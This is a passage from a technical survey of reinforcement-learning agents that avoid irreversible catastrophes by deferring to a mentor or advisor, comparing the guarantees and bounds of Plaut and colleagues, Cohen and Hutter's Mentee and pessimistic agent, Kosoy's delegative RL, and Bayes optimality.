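The agent can't ask the mentor about every state, so it has to apply what it learns about some states to others. The *local generalization* assumption allows this. Under this assumption, if the agent in state $s$ does what the mentor would do in another state $s'$, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's choice in $s$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

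How strong this is depends on how one encodes the states. In the earlier example of the door with a light, the mentor goes through on green and around on red, and going through on red is fatal. If the encoding puts the two colours 1 apart, $L = 1$ is enough. If it puts them 0.001 apart, $L$ has to be 1,000, and the guarantee becomes a thousand times weaker. Local generalization thus plays a role similar to that of the conditions on abstractions.

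The algorithm and its proof come from a chain of three reductions:

1. Start with a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer after every prediction. If the answers arrive only at $k$ randomly chosen steps on average, the bound on its wrong predictions grows by a factor of at most $T/k$.
2. Add a check for unfamiliar situations. The agent follows the learner's prediction only if the mentor has shown the same action in a recorded state within distance ε. Otherwise it asks. A wrong prediction then raises the probability of catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon$.
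3. Convert safety into reward. An algorithm whose total excess risk of catastrophe is at most $\rho$, for every admissible definition of "catastrophe", has a regret of at most $(T+1)\rho$.

The last reduction works because the agent never uses rewards, so a single run satisfies the safety bound for all definitions of catastrophe at once. This is needed because avoiding disaster in one particular MDP does not ensure high reward there. One can therefore choose a definition that covers any set of states the agent might enter more often than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states, and the safety bound limits both.

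With $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the total excess risk shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ as the planned lifetime grows. Regret and the expected number of questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret. Both are sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches at least the mentor's while it asks less and less often. But if the state has many dimensions, this takes very long:

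| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of $T$ at a million steps | Steps until the share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | $10^4$ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.18 | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |

The cause is the number of questions needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space, not irreversibility, since Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinite MDPs without traps has the same exponent.

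The theorem also requires the agent to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Either this class must be simple enough to learn from any sequence of states, or the next state must always be somewhat random. The agent must also measure distances between states without error, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, and Plaut and colleagues call that a major open problem. Their agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will ever do better than the mentor.

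### Mentors in general environments

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that does not rely on MDPs or distances. It keeps beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. When it does not defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. If the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

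Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Since only Mentee had a mentor, the result shows the benefit of safe advice more than the quality of the learning rule.

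Mentee's guarantee compares the two policies from the agent's current history:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi}_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_t)\big] \ge 0$$

An agent in a trap also meets this condition, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. Mentee never has to explore on its own, but it can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on a false belief.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this remaining risk in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent collects the environments in its class in order of current weight, highest first, until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. It also samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks the mentor when the mentor's value in that sample exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random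 margin, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

The agent has the same limiting guarantees as Mentee, but it also has a safety guarantee that applies to its whole life. Let $E$ be any event that a program can detect quickly enough, for example in polynomial time if the class contains all polynomial-time environments. Then, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Only the mentor can do so. Here $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses a twin $\mu_E$ that behaves like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards, and $c_E$ is the ratio of the twin's prior weight to that of $\mu$.

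Until $E$ happens, both environments predict every observation equally well, so this ratio stays constant. The weight of $\mu$ can fall through bad luck, but the probability that it ever drops to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably never leaves the agent's set. While it remains there, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

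The dogmatic prior uses the same construction but gives its twins a large weight. Here the twin needs only enough weight to enter the set, because the agent considers the worst case rather than the average.

The designers don't have to describe $E$, but the $\beta$ they need depends on it. If $w_\mu = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires $1-\beta = 10^{-7}$. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help. If that raises the weight of $\mu$ to 0.9, $1-\beta$ can be about $10^{-5}$.

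The guarantee also applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. An agent this pessimistic would probably never try a new and better method unless the mentor had tried it first. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

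Cohen and Hutter give no finite bounds on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and they say it is tractable only for very simple classes.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* sets a higher standard, which is the optimal policy in the true environment, measured from the start. Traps therefore count in full. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each consisting of a finite MDP and a policy that the advisor might follow in it. The advisor doesn't have to be good, only *ε-sane*. In every state, a sane advisor

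- never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and
- takes a long-run optimal action with a probability of more than ε.

The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since a remote possibility of danger could otherwise make it delegate forever.

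For example, in the two ledge environments, a sane advisor steps off with probability greater than ε in $B$ but never in $A$, where the drop is deadly. Suppose ε = 0.1, and the agent starts with equal weights on both environments and delegates whenever it draws $B$. If it is really in $A$, it learns that the drop is deadly without anyone falling, because the advisor stays every time and each stay lowers the weight of $B$. After 44 delegations, that weight is below 1 per cent, since $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01.

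For a given list of hypotheses, the agent's starting value gap is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The gap therefore tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even if the advisor is mediocre. In a bandit, where nothing is fatal, an advisor who chooses at random is sane for any ε below one over the number of arms. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would keep losing reward, so the agent must learn more than the advisor shows it to meet the bound.

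The bound is very loose, and it grows with the number $N$ of hypotheses at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, it falls below 0.1 only if $1-\gamma$ is less than about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, ignoring an unspecified constant. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

### Weighing the risk by the prior

Bayes optimality needs no mentor, and it counts the full loss from falling into a trap because it measures value from the start. If the agent on the ledge gives weight $p$ to $B$ and $1-p$ to $A$, stepping off has expected value $p$ and staying has value 1/2. The Bayes-optimal agent steps off if $p$ is above 1/2. At $p = 0.6$, it accepts a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing forever. It has no reason to wait, because staying on the ledge reveals nothing.

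With the same beliefs, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 has to consider both environments. The worst-case value of stepping off is then 0, so the agent stays or asks its mentor. At β = 0.5, it considers only $B$, so it steps off too. A pessimistic agent therefore still depends on its prior, but only to decide which environments to consider.

In the forum discussion, Wei Dai asked why the theorem on destruction was not just an argument for Bayes optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring at a sensible point. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which a familiar action always gives a reward of 1/2, while an unfamiliar one gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that this step never comes. At γ = 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt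 at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops.

Cohen told Dai that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But Cohen added that nothing ensures it strikes the right balance, because how much it explores depends on its prior. Cohen therefore saw a mentor as a useful addition to a Bayesian agent, and Mentee is built this way.

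| Approach | Standard of comparison | Environments | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong asymptotic optimality | best policy from the agent's own history | all computable | safety |
| Plaut and colleagues | mentor, from the same start | MDPs with visible states and local generalization | independence, generality, any promise to beat the mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | mentor, from the agent's own history, plus a limit on new events | any countable class for the reward result, a complexity class for the safety result | independence, finite bounds, new methods |
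| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | best policy, from the start | a finite list of finite MDPs | independence, generality |
| Bayes optimality | all policies, from the start, averaged over the prior | any class with a prior | objectivity |

The mentor-based results also differ when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor steps off the ledge in $A$, an agent that follows has no regret by the standard of Plaut and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows the mentor to cause the fall, and in a world with many ledges the theorem would then no longer rule out falls by the agent. Such an advisor isn't sane as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* defines the term, so that paper's theorem doesn't apply. A mentor can be safe without recognising every danger. A pilot who has never considered some fatal sequence of control inputs is very unlikely to produce it, but might not stop an autopilot that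 was about to try it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes.
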